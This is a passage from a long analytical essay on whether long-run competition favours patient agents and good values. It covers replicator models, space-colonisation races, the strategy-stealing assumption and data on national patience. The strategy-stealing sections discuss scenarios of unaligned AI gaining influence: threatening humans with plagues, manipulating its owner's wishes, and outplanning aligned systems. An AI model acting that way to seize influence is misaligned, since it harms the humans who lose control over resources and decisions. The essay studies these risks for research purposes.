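Selection could also act on organisations. Hanson thinks humans may keep organisations focused on the short term, so he suggests freeing some from tight human control and selecting those that plan well. He is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences conflict with those of living humans, but he fears that otherwise everyone will continue to neglect the future.

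*Long Views Are Competitive* explains why competition matters more over longer periods. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the next year but is less likely to survive for decades. It also criticizes most people who claim to take a long view for debating what they want and assuming that someone can bring competition under control.

Hanson and Christiano both expect selection to favor patience, but they disagree about what patient agents will want. Christiano thinks selection will be roughly neutral between patient agents' goals, since an altruist and an egoist will both gather resources first. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will come to value having more descendants, and will know that they do. He thinks this simple, abstract goal would guide them better in unfamiliar environments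 than the mess of habits and desires humans have now.

On this view, altruism is a handicap whenever it requires a sacrifice. Hanson gives the example of someone who builds a useful bridge. If building it reduces the long-run reproduction of whatever led them to do so, such as their genes or culture, there will be fewer bridge builders later. A commenter replied that the relevant measure is broader than the number of descendants. In biology, helping a sibling's children also spreads one's genes, and for artificial minds the measure would depend on how they reproduce.

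The disagreement is about timing. An altruist who spends nothing on good works will keep up with a rival who cares only about expansion. If the altruist spends 1% of its resources a year on things that do not help it grow, its size relative to the rival halves about every 70 years. Christiano's altruists can therefore keep their share by postponing good works until the competition ends, but if it never ends, they must either postpone them forever or gradually lose share.

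Hanson thinks only a strong government could prevent this, by stopping evolution across the whole civilisation. He rejects that option because the civilisation might slowly rot, and because the policy would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens.

### Vallinder's two questions

In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder examines Hanson's prediction as a claim about culture. Cultural traits can evolve if they vary, people pass them on, and some survive and spread better than others. Unlike genes, they also pass between unrelated people, who copy whoever seems successful or prestigious.

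He first asks whether long-range planning will become more feasible. He adds to Hanson's examples chimpanzees and ravens, which can plan tool use several hours ahead. He concedes that these are few cases to extrapolate from, but can imagine technologies that would extend the trend.

The trend itself gives little reason to expect planning over centuries. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and on Hanson's account it has taken roughly that long to get from one-year plans to plans for a few years. Hanson also argues that planners have little incentive to get the distant future right, which better forecasting technology alone would not change. A failed five-year plan can ruin the career of the person who proposed it, but someone who proposes a fifty-year plan can have a long, comfortable career before anyone finds out that it was wrong. The case for much longer plans has to rest on new technology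 or new institutions, such as the prediction markets Hanson favours.

Vallinder also asks whether planning with distant consequences in mind would bring enough of an advantage to dominate. He cites research linking patience to national income and concludes that long views may help in at least some environments. But the patience that helps people finish school or build a factory extends over years or decades, and someone could have plenty of it without caring at all about what happens in a thousand years.

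Hanson himself mentions contrary evidence. Even when developers select machine learning systems for how a game ends, the systems succeed mostly by reacting to the current situation. A firm could likewise last for a century by copying whatever worked last year. Explicit concern for the long run is only one possible way to survive long-run competition.

Copying also makes it harder for long-term values to spread. Rivals can adopt the methods of successful planners, such as better forecasts and slower spending, without adopting their goals. People also tend to be conformists, disproportionately likely to adopt whatever is already most common. If 1% of a population holds some value, a conformist has less than a 1% chance of adopting it. New values therefore face resistance while they are rare, which is when they most need an advantage.

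Selection also requires continued competition. A commenter on *Long Views Are Competitive* argued that competition between states has been weak since 1945, because the great powers have enforced a norm against conquest and badly run states now survive. Vallinder notes that the usual competitive pressures stop acting on any feature of society that becomes locked in.

### Crawford's model

Crawford turned Christiano's argument into a model of competing groups. He divides people who care about the distant future into "aligned longtermists", whose values are close to Christiano's, and fanatics, whose values are very different. Everyone else is a "shorttermist". Each group has a propagation rate, which determines how quickly it grows, whether by having children or by winning converts.

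The model uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. If group *i* makes up a fraction *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of the population and has the propagation rate *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

d*x*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f̄*),

where *f̄* is the average rate across the whole population, with each group weighted by its size. A group's share rises when its rate is above the average and falls when it is below.

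The equation becomes simpler if one compares two groups. Dividing by *x*<sub>*i*</sub> gives the growth rate of each share, and subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the average. For aligned longtermists L and shorttermists S, this leaves

d/d*t* ln(*x*<sub>L</sub>/*x*<sub>S</sub>) = *f*<sub>L</sub> − *f*<sub>S</sub>.

The ratio between the two groups has a proportional growth rate equal to the difference between their propagation rates. Other groups in the population do not affect this ratio. Patient and impatient savers follow the same rule, except that the difference is between their discount rates.

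Crawford begins with a favourable case, in which there are no fanatics and aligned longtermists start at 1% of the population. He reports that if their propagation rate is 10% higher over a year, they will reach 5% within seven years. By his equation, this would take between 16 and 17 years, because the ratio between the groups has to grow by a factor of 99/19, or about 5.2, which takes ln(5.2)/0.1 years at a difference of 0.1 a year. After seven years, their share would be only about 2%. His figures for a rate 50% higher, 10% of the population within 5 years and 60% within 10, do fit the equation.

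The error does not affect which group wins, but even the corrected timetable is optimistic. In Crawford's 10% case, one group's growth factor is 10% higher than the other's each year, which is a very large advantage. Vallinder cites an estimate that Christianity, one of the most successful movements in history, grew from 1,000 people in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, or by about 40% a decade (3.4% a year). With an advantage of 3.4 percentage points a year, a group that started at 1% of the population would need about 136 years to reach half. Crawford also considers a 10% advantage per decade, with which it would take about 460 years.

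### When a lasting advantage is not enough

Crawford offers a proof that aligned longtermists will approach 100% of the population if their propagation rate is always higher than that of shorttermists, but this is not quite true as stated. The logarithm of the ratio of longtermists to shorttermists grows each year by the difference between their propagation rates, so the ratio rises without limit only if the sum of these differences does. If the difference stays positive but shrinks quickly enough, the sum is finite and the longtermist share levels off below 100%.

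Suppose the difference starts at 0.1 a year and decays by 5% a year, so it equals 0.1*e*<sup>−0.05*t*</sup>. Over all future time it adds up to 2, so the ratio can grow by a factor of only *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. Aligned longtermists who began at 1% of the population would keep gaining but never reach 7%. If the difference shrank more slowly, as 0.1/(1 + *t*/20), the sum would have no limit and they would reach half of the population in about 180 years.

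The mistake comes near the end of the proof. Crawford correctly says that a rising share with an upper bound must settle at some level. He then argues that this level cannot be below 100%, because the share would still be rising there. But if the difference in rates shrinks to zero over time, the share can level off below 100%. The proof works if the difference stays above some fixed positive amount.

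Value drift is a realistic reason for the difference to fade. Suppose aligned longtermists would gain on shorttermists by *g* a year if nobody changed sides, but a fraction *m* of them drift into shorttermism each year. As aligned longtermists become more common, the people they lose add proportionally more to the shorttermists, until both groups grow at the same rate. This happens when aligned longtermists make up a share of 1 − *m*/*g* of the population. If *g* is 2% and *m* is 1%, their share levels off at half. If *m* is larger than *g*, their share falls toward zero.

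In this example, if half the children of patient parents turn out impatient and a generation lasts 30 years, the loss is about 2.3% a year. Patient people would need an advantage larger than that just to survive, unless enough people from other families became patient.

### Adding fanatics

Crawford's main objection concerns patient people with bad values. He gives the examples of religious fundamentalists, Nazis, Maoists and ethnic supremacists, who have visions of how the world should be and would presumably take any opportunity to impose them. In his illustration, aligned longtermists start at 1% of the population with a propagation rate of 1.5, and one fanatical group starts at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8. Everyone else has a rate of 1. Solving the replicator equation for these numbers gives the following shares:

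| Time steps | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% |

Aligned longtermists gain share at first because most of the population grows more slowly than they do. Their share peaks at just over 20%, when the average propagation rate reaches theirs, and then falls. The ratio of fanatics to aligned longtermists grows at 0.3 per step throughout, even while the aligned longtermists' share is rising.

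In this example, patient people come to dominate, as Christiano predicted, and shorttermists almost disappear. But his forecast of a good future fails, because selection among patient people favours those who spread fastest. Crawford considers whether aligned longtermists could prevent this by locking in their values before fanatics outnumber them. The two groups become equal in size after about 5.4 steps, when each makes up only 11% of the population, so the aligned longtermists would have to impose their values on a large majority.

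Crawford does not claim that his numbers are likely. He finds it equally implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster than aligned longtermists and that aligned longtermists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. He shows that aligned longtermists can win even if some fanatical group is spreading faster than they are at every moment. In this second case, they start at 5% of the population and grow at a constant rate of 1.5, against ten fanatical groups that start at 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2, while the other nine grow at 0.8. Each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so aligned longtermists make up about 95% of the population by the end of it.

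History offers some support for this more hopeful case. Crawford cites Nazism and Maoism as proof that fanatical movements can spread quickly when people are afraid and want a strong group identity. But Nazi Germany lost its war within a few years and the Cultural Revolution ended in the 1970s, so neither movement grew rapidly for long. Medieval Christian fundamentalism, which Crawford also mentions, is a more worrying example because it lasted for centuries.

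Crawford also considers how influence per person might differ between groups. Aligned longtermists may have more influence because they reason well and are willing to compromise, while fanatics may have more because they seize power ruthlessly and silence dissent. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to the relative rates, especially far into the future. This seems right, and it weakens Christiano's forecast, but it doesn't show that a bad outcome is likely.

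### Short-sighted actors and cautious altruists

Crawford also doubts that patient people will have more influence than shorttermists, even if there are no fanatics. People who care only about the near term can still change the distant future, for instance by reshaping institutions to suit themselves. He gives the example of Donald Trump, whom he considers a shorttermist. Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

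Aligned longtermists, by contrast, have three reasons to hesitate before doing anything extreme or irreversible, according to Crawford. They are more sensitive to the scale of what could go wrong, more aware that they cannot predict the consequences of their actions, and less sure that they would endorse their current values after further thought.

Christiano replied to his LessWrong critic that competitors without foresight are weak unless they win irreversibly. This addresses many of the cases Crawford has in mind. If a short-sighted leader damages an institution, patient people can repair it once they have more influence. For example, the United States rejoined the Paris agreement in 2021, though Trump ordered a second withdrawal in 2025.

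But people who care only about the near term may still plan skilfully for it. The exception for irreversible victories is also a large one, because selection takes time. The patient saver in the earlier example needed 230 years to catch up. If short-sighted actors had a 0.1% chance each year of doing something irreversible, they would have about a 21% chance of doing so within that period. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 90%.

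A short-sighted actor who caused such an event might not benefit from it. Someone who starts a nuclear war to win a border dispute may determine what the next million years are like without advancing their own values. Crawford's objection therefore does not settle who will hold the largest share of influence if civilisation continues undisturbed, but it gives a strong reason to doubt that this will happen for long enough.

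Cautious altruists can still outgrow short-sighted people, since saving money, raising children and persuading others are not radical acts. Caution is likely to be a greater disadvantage against fanatics, who care about the distant future just as much and, as Crawford observes, are less likely to hesitate before using technology in radical ways to spread their values.

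## Thought experiments about competition between value systems

The fanatics win in Crawford's model because he chose numbers that make them spread faster. The model doesn't explain why bad values would spread faster than good ones, and several writers have used thought experiments to look for a reason. They imagine agents that are equally capable but want different things, and ask whether that difference alone would put some of them at a disadvantage. Christiano had argued that it would not, because agents with very different final goals need much the same means and behave alike while competing for those means.

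### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring advanced civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to use star systems to support large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare or even negative welfare. If the Locusts were bound to take almost everything, nobody could do much about the loss. But if the two civilisations split the universe evenly and without waste, the outcome would be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

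Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts:

1. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start to create welfare.
2. The fastest colonists would probably be von Neumann probes, machines that fly to a star and build more probes there. Each would need an AI, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create welfare later might add a billionth to that.
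3. The rest of the probe could outweigh its data storage by orders of magnitude, so the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion.
4. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would matter far more.
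5. The race has an end. The universe is expanding, so only galaxies within a few billion light years are potentially reachable. If space and resources went on for ever, even a tiny penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals and take nearly everything.
6. Digital probes can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, so mutation would be many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

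The instructions could omit any description of a good world and direct the probe to obey later orders that travel behind the frontier. This would suit a civilisation that had not yet decided what it wanted.

The case assumes that interstellar colonisation is possible. Beckstead reviewed the literature and found no books or scientific papers arguing that it is infeasible in principle.

### How small the penalty has to be

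A rough calculation shows how much depends on the third step. Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light years apart, each keeps whatever it reaches first, and the reachable region is a ball with a radius of 10 billion light years. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction *ε*, they arrive first only inside a sphere with a radius of about 5/*ε* light years. Ignoring the expansion of space during the journey, their share of the reachable region is as follows:

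| Speed penalty | Eudaimonian share |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | just under 50% |
| One part in 10 billion | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 12.5% |
| One part in 100 million | about 0.01% |

The Eudaimonians' share collapses at a penalty of around one part in a billion because they then fall 10 light years behind over the whole journey, which equals the initial distance between the two civilisations. If the rivals had started on opposite sides of the Milky Way, about 100,000 light years apart, the share would collapse only at a penalty ten thousand times larger.

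Shulman's example therefore shows that good values do not inevitably create a competitive disadvantage large enough to matter, but it cannot show that the real disadvantage would be small enough. If the two civilisations began as neighbours, the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything even with a disadvantage of one part in a million, which no business or army today would notice.

### Objections from Shulman's readers

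One commenter broadly agreed but said the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control, since the Eudaimonians must compete as aggressively as everyone else and then stop. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Another commenter worried that if attackers can seize developed star systems, the Eudaimonians may have to spend all their resources on weapons and have none left to make anyone happy. Shulman answered that interstellar distances are very large. He granted that the need for defence could ruin very slow plans, such as extracting a star's energy over trillions of years to run more computation at lower temperatures, but said that a threatened civilisation could still use its resources quickly.

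Nobody knows whether attack or defence has the advantage between stars, but the answer probably matters more than the mass of a probe's instructions. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, rejects his "Hobbesian picture" of the consequences of colonising space as largely flawed.

The same commenter asked who would build the Eudaimonian probes, since their happy cargo would not benefit the builders personally. Shulman thought the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would support machines that only multiply. Probes with a further purpose could provide a buffer against aliens and send back scientific information. Within the galaxy, they could also ship materials home on orbits lasting millions of years.

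The commenter also suggested that the probes might suffer during the expansion, since they might be sentient and running out of energy might feel to them like starvation. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of propulsion, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. Even if their control systems had terrible experiences, he thought the resources later devoted to happy lives would far outweigh them. The commenter conceded that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

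That reply works only if the happy phase arrives. If the Eudaimonians lost the race, or never felt safe enough to end it, no later happiness would compensate for the suffering.

### Life at Hanson's frontier

Robin Hanson had already modelled this kind of race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows a colony that eventually launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so they go to whoever arrives first.

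Suppose a colony has resources *R* to spend on seeds, each seed costs *C*, and one seed in *A* survives the journey. The average number of new colonies per old colony is then

*G* = *R*/(*CA*).

If colonists at the very front could keep *G* above 1, some could trade part of this growth for speed by launching earlier or flying further between stops. They would pull ahead and become the new front. Selection therefore continues until *G* equals 1 at the fastest speed colonists can sustain. At that point, only one of a frontier colony's seeds survives on average, however many it launches.

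A colony at this limit has no spare resources. If it uses 1% of *R* to make its members happy, *G* falls to 0.99 and its lineage shrinks unless it slows down. But it would devote far more resources to each probe if that improved the probe's chance of survival enough. If one unshielded seed in a trillion survives, shielding that halves the risk per light year would let one in a million survive, so the colony would accept using up to a million times as many resources per seed.

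Like Christiano, Hanson finds that selection favours patience. In his model, colonists in a steadily moving wave have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. This is little comfort, because they care about the distant future only as a place for their descendants to stay near the front.

Agreeing to slow down would be difficult. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), an email to the computer scientist Wei Dai, Hanson discussed colonists who slip ahead of an agreed frontier. Since everyone already travels at the fastest sustainable speed, the resources needed to catch them rise roughly exponentially with their lead. His later essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) adds that a central government could enforce rules only while its own economy and technology were still growing quickly, and that it would be too late once growth slowed and enough varied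 colonists had left.

Shulman argued in response that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, whenever expanding faster increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives. They would stop as the reachable universe filled up, because burning the last few star systems would gain them nothing. The Locusts would carry on, for instance by dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that might speed up the frontier by one part in a trillion.

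Hanson's essay partly supports Shulman. Colonists who fall far behind the front can give up the race and settle where they are, and competition selects only weakly against lineages that leave a few such settlers behind. In his model, even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders with few resources. A region's character long after the wave has passed therefore depends on which frontier colonists left settlers there. If half of the frontier colonists were Eudaimonians who left settlers, about half of the region could be Eudaimonian.

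The two writers differ mainly over how faithfully values are copied. Hanson assumes that colonists vary enough, over enough generations, for selection to find the fastest strategies. A finite universe doesn't rule this out, since a wave that travels 10 billion light years in hops of 100 light years passes through 100 million generations. Shulman's argument requires error correction that keeps faster, less benevolent variants from appearing among the Eudaimonians during all that time.

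Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that the assumptions behind his frontier will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### When competition acts on minds

Shulman's Eudaimonians can postpone happiness because it is something they make and do not need in order to compete. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a less favorable possibility, in which competition gradually changes the competitors.

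In his first scenario, people become uploads, which are computer emulations of their brains. They find it cheaper to hire a specialised module for arithmetic than to do their own, and later hire modules for language and for decisions about their lives. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy could contain structures far more intricate than anything today, but nobody whose welfare matters. In his second scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no time for humour, love, art or games, because success comes from nonstop, repetitive work.

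Bostrom thinks art and play could survive as signals of ability, as the peacock's tail does, but that we can't rely on this. Advanced minds may reproduce without courtship, and auditors could verify someone's abilities using fewer resources than a display would. Some displays of ability, such as gang violence, also aren't worth preserving.

An owner might use mindless machines for work and spend the proceeds on good lives, which would be a commercial version of Shulman's plan. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a similar arrangement in a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what those values aim to protect. Labour can become ruthlessly efficient without any change in the values that direct it or in what those values aim to protect.

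Bostrom doubts that markets would reliably produce this result. The efficient agents might rob the others, openly or by influencing governments. People who enjoy good lives might drift towards other values, or have children who do. And if a million people want such lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for them.

Bostrom also considers it a disaster if people with worthwhile lives survive but control an ever smaller fraction of wealth, because others will use resources that could have supported more such lives. He proposes taxing mindless forms of organisation and subsidising worthwhile ones. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. He acknowledges that creating one could increase the risk of a permanent, oppressive regime.

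Bostrom wants to undermine the belief that we can trust evolution to produce good outcomes. He does not predict either scenario, because his argument requires only that nobody can rule them out. But the scenarios are a serious problem for Christiano's forecast only if owners cannot keep their values separate from the machinery that competes on their behalf.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano made the idea of shared means more precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

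Christiano applied this to a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, which does not share human aims, controls 1%. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as large a share as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together should expect to keep 99%.

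The argument depends on the assumption that for every strategy the AI could use to influence the long run, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for. Flexibility matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

Christiano finds the assumption most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can invest exactly as an unaligned one does and pay the profits into a different account. Some other strategies work better for groups with more members. If people prefer to work with those who share their values, for example, a majority benefits more than a minority does. A majority can therefore use a minority's strategies, but a minority can't always use a majority's.

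The assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, and Christiano expected an aligned AI to find it independently. Commenters sometimes took the assumption to mean that humans would watch an unaligned AI and imitate it. One compared this to a gunfighter who decides to copy his opponent's plan of shooting first and dies before he can draw.

### Where strategy-stealing fails

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and he considered AI alignment the most important. If people can build powerful AI but can't choose its aims, people with some values will have no capable AI to act for them. For example, if every powerful AI inevitably made paperclips its goal, building one would be an excellent strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips, and it would be useless to everyone else.

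Humans depend on their bodies and on one another, so an AI that needs no ecosystem can threaten to release a plague, and humans have no equivalent threat to make. Similarly, suppose that 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't make the same threat if it cares more about the world's survival. People who care less about survival can also use risky technologies that others avoid.

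A later commenter thought that even a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources might defeat everyone else with a surprise attack, because attack is currently easier than defence. The hidden group does seem to have an advantage, since nobody can strike first at an enemy they don't know exists. The scenario also fits the exception Christiano made in 2013 for rivals who win irreversibly.

Persuasion affects what people want as well as how much they control. If an AI is instructed to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by manipulating the owner. People could protect themselves by avoiding most conversations, but few would accept living that way. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. A simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might win converts more easily than a subtle view, even if the subtle view is better.

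Christiano worried much less about value drift between generations, partly because he sympathised with future people whose values had developed from his own. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, after which handing over to a new generation would be optional. He was more concerned about unusual changes, such as those genetic engineering might cause.

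People also care about things other than the distant future. If the AI spends all of its 1% on long-run influence and humans spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of that spending is about 9%. Christiano suggested, as he had in 2013, comparing only the long-term part of everyone's preferences, so that the AI gains a one-time advantage that does not compound. Wei Dai called this too glib, because on reflection people might wish they had given the long term much more weight. Even a one-time loss could then take away much of the universe's potential value.

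Dai also objected that an AI serving its owner's short-term wishes may gather the resources the owner thinks are useful, while an unaligned AI plans far ahead and gathers better ones. He compared the owner to someone playing chess against a superhuman program, who knows that the program's position is improving but cannot find a better move. Christiano answered that an owner could ask the AI for flexible influence in general and let it work out how to get it. This helps only if the AI can judge which resources will be useful without knowing what its owner ultimately wants.

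Dai also imagined a case in which the most effective strategy is to create suffering minds to do the work. A rival that doesn't mind their suffering can use this strategy freely, while a humane agent must either refuse to use it or do great harm. Shulman's Eudaimonians would face the same choice if probes that suffer were much faster than probes that don't.

Christiano concluded that the assumption was plausible enough to serve as a default. One reviewer of his post thought the list of exceptions was persuasive evidence that the assumption was mostly false. The exceptions show that equal resources don't guarantee equal influence, but few come with an estimate of their size. An asymmetry that reduces good values' share by a tenth once matters far less than one that reduces it every year.

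### Keeping competition away from deliberation

In 2021 Christiano wrote a post about separating deliberation from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean the process by which people work out what they want, including learning, arguing and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, fighting wars and running political campaigns. He feared that competition would push people to adopt whatever ideas spread best, and to hand decisions to AI before they trusted its judgement.

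Rivals could agree to stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to give up economic growth as well as war, since either could bring a lasting advantage. Christiano preferred to let competition continue while protecting deliberation from it. AI systems would earn, build and defend on people's behalf, giving people the time and safety to decide what to do with the results.

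This applies Shulman's plan to Earth, with people's conclusions replacing the instructions that the probe receives later. It depends on people being able to trust AI with their interests and being safe from manipulation while they think. If either condition fails, people may keep all their resources and still use them for something they would once have rejected.

### Whether goodness can compete

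In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated two problems that writers on this subject often confuse. The first is competition that leaves both sides worse off, such as an arms race. Both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to negotiate, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will help agents avoid many losses of this kind. The second problem arises when one side's values make it more competitive, because that side has no reason to agree to limits.

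Shulman's main example is the Locusts. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets a colonist reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants paperclips would rather turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would agree with the Eudaimonians not to burn anything. The Locusts would refuse, because they want to burn the galaxy. The Eudaimonians could match their speed by burning galaxies too, but they might then have little left to enjoy.

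How much this matters again depends on whether colonists can hold what they reach. Carlsmith was surprised how confidently people told him that defence would have the advantage in space. A commenter on the transcript put the chance of this at perhaps 80%, and estimated that letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter also said that a race to launch probes could disadvantage those who want to stop and reflect first. By the earlier calculation, a delay of about ten years would be enough to matter between civilisations ten light years apart.

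Carlsmith also questioned whether a Locust world would be worthless. Locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious, Locusts would be conscious. He was more doubtful that they would feel pleasure, and he noted that agents who cooperate because it benefits them need not be kind to the weak.

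He concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures would probably require people to prevent Locust-like values from gaining power. This also frightened him, because the institutions needed to do this could become tyrannical or stop the growth and learning that make a good future worth having.

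## Historical data on patience and on how long values last

If selection already favours patience, even weakly, patient people should have gained somewhat relative to impatient people. If values pass between generations even moderately well, at least a few long-term projects should have outlived their founders with their purposes intact. Economists and historians have collected evidence on both points, though few had Christiano's question in mind.

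### Patience and national income

The largest set of data on patience comes from the Global Preferences Survey, which the polling company Gallup ran in 2012 with representative samples in 76 countries. *Patience and Comparative Development* (Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues, 2022) compares the answers of 80,377 people with their countries' incomes. Interviewers asked each person to choose between a hypothetical payment today and a larger one in 12 months. They raised or lowered the later payment over five rounds to find the smallest amount for which the person would wait. People also rated their willingness to give something up now for a later benefit, and researchers combined the two measures into a single patience score.

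Patient countries tend to be much richer. A country's average patience has a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of its income per person, and statistically accounts for 39% of the variation between countries. A country whose average patience is one standard deviation above another's has, on average, about 2.4 times the income per person. Patient countries also save more and have more schooling. They have also grown faster since the Second World War, even after allowing for how rich they were at the start.

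The growth result is the closest the data come to showing that patient societies gain influence, rather than merely having a lot of it. But the survey measured patience near the end of the growth period, so nobody knows whether these countries were already patient in 1950.

The survey also measured altruism, which has no consistent relationship with national income or saving. If anything, more altruistic countries had less capital and less schooling after controlling for patience and the survey's other measures. This fits the economic models of saving, in which how much people save doesn't depend on what the wealth is for.

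### Why the correlation does not show that patience came first

Wealth might make people patient, since someone who needs food this week cannot wait a year for a larger payment. Sunde and colleagues looked for this effect in countries that produce a lot of oil, whose income depends largely on geology, and found that people there were no more patient than people elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that money alone creates patience, although oil revenue often reaches only a small part of the population.

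Good institutions might also produce both patience and wealth. Where courts are corrupt and governments seize savings, even patient people have good reason to take the money today, and the same conditions keep the country poor. The interviewers told respondents to assume that prices would not rise, but respondents could still doubt that the later payment would arrive. When Sunde and colleagues added measures of property rights and democracy to a comparison within continents, the estimated effect of patience fell by more than half but remained statistically significant.

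The relationship is also far weaker within countries. Across 648 regions, the estimated effect of patience on income falls by a factor of seven when regions are compared only with others in the same country. Among individuals it falls by a factor of six, and a person one standard deviation more patient than a compatriot has a household income only about 6% higher. Sunde and colleagues attribute the difference partly to measurement error and partly to feedback within an economy, such as educated workers making one another more productive. The same pattern could also arise if some unmeasured feature of rich countries explained most of the international correlation, and they do not claim to have ruled this out.

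The survey's short horizon is an even bigger limitation for Christiano's purposes. In the economic model that Sunde and colleagues fitted to the data, people value next year at 93% to 95% of this year. At those rates, an outcome a century away carries less than 1% of the weight it would have today, so the survey provides almost no evidence about people who care about the year 3000.

Influence comes from population as well as income. Rich countries generally have lower birth rates than poor ones, so the patient populations in the survey may be gaining wealth while their share of the world's people shrinks.

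### Returns above growth

If many people or institutions took a very long view, their saving should have pushed down the return on capital. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that financial returns have instead long stayed well above growth rates. He regards this as perhaps the strongest evidence that people and institutions neglect the future. He gives no figures, but if, for example, investments return 5% a year and the economy grows at 3%, a fund that reinvests everything doubles its share of the economy about every 35 years. Its share would grow from a millionth to a thousandth in about 350 years.

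Individuals die before they can collect such a reward, but nations, religions and firms can last long enough to do so. Hanson considers several reasons why they don't. Genes may still control how far ahead cultures look, in which case Rogers's halving of concern with each generation would apply to institutions too. Or successful groups may have learned not to trust people with long-term plans and large reserves, because the plans are usually bad and the people steal the reserves. Hanson leans towards a third explanation, that cultures learn slowly and have so far learned to invest for the long run in only a few areas.

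As evidence that large plans go badly, he says projects costing more than a billion dollars each take up 8% of world output, and usually overrun and cost more than they are worth. The clearest exception he finds to short-term behaviour is religious and ideological recruitment. Groups spend heavily on teaching the young and winning converts, perhaps because dishonest officials can't steal followers as they can money.

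High returns are weaker evidence of impatience than Hanson suggests. By the growth formula used earlier, if *γ* is 2, even a saver with a discount rate of zero needs a 4% return to keep pace with an economy growing at 2% a year. The gap between returns and growth does show that few savers are trying to increase their share of the world's resources without limit.

The gap may also compensate investors for risk. Published returns usually come from markets that survived, and they leave out losses to embezzlement by trustees. If war, confiscation and fraud destroy 2% of long-term funds each year, a two-point gap brings no gain on average. It would help to know how much of the market return real funds keep over very long periods.

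### Franklin's two-hundred-year funds

Benjamin Franklin, the American statesman and inventor, set up such a test on purpose. A French mathematician had mocked American optimism with a story about a man who leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. According to the newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993), Franklin wrote back to thank him for a great idea. Franklin, in the *Codicil to his Will* of 1789, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions that covered two centuries:

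1. Each city would lend the money at 5% a year to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. A borrower needed two guarantors and had to repay a tenth of the loan each year, which the city would then lend to someone else.
2. After 100 years each fund would have reached £131,000. The city would spend £100,000 on public works and go on lending the remaining £31,000.
3. After another 100 years each fund would hold £4,061,000. The city would receive £1,061,000 and the state £3 million.

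The arithmetic is right, since money growing at 5% a year multiplies by about 131 in a century. Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, used the gold value of the pound to convert the plan into dollars, and the first column of figures below follows his conversion.

| | Plan for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $4,867 | $4,867 | $4,867 |
| After about 100 years | $637,518 | about $383,000 | about $100,000 |
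| Carried into the second century | $150,863 | $102,083 (in 1894) | $39,274 (in 1907) |
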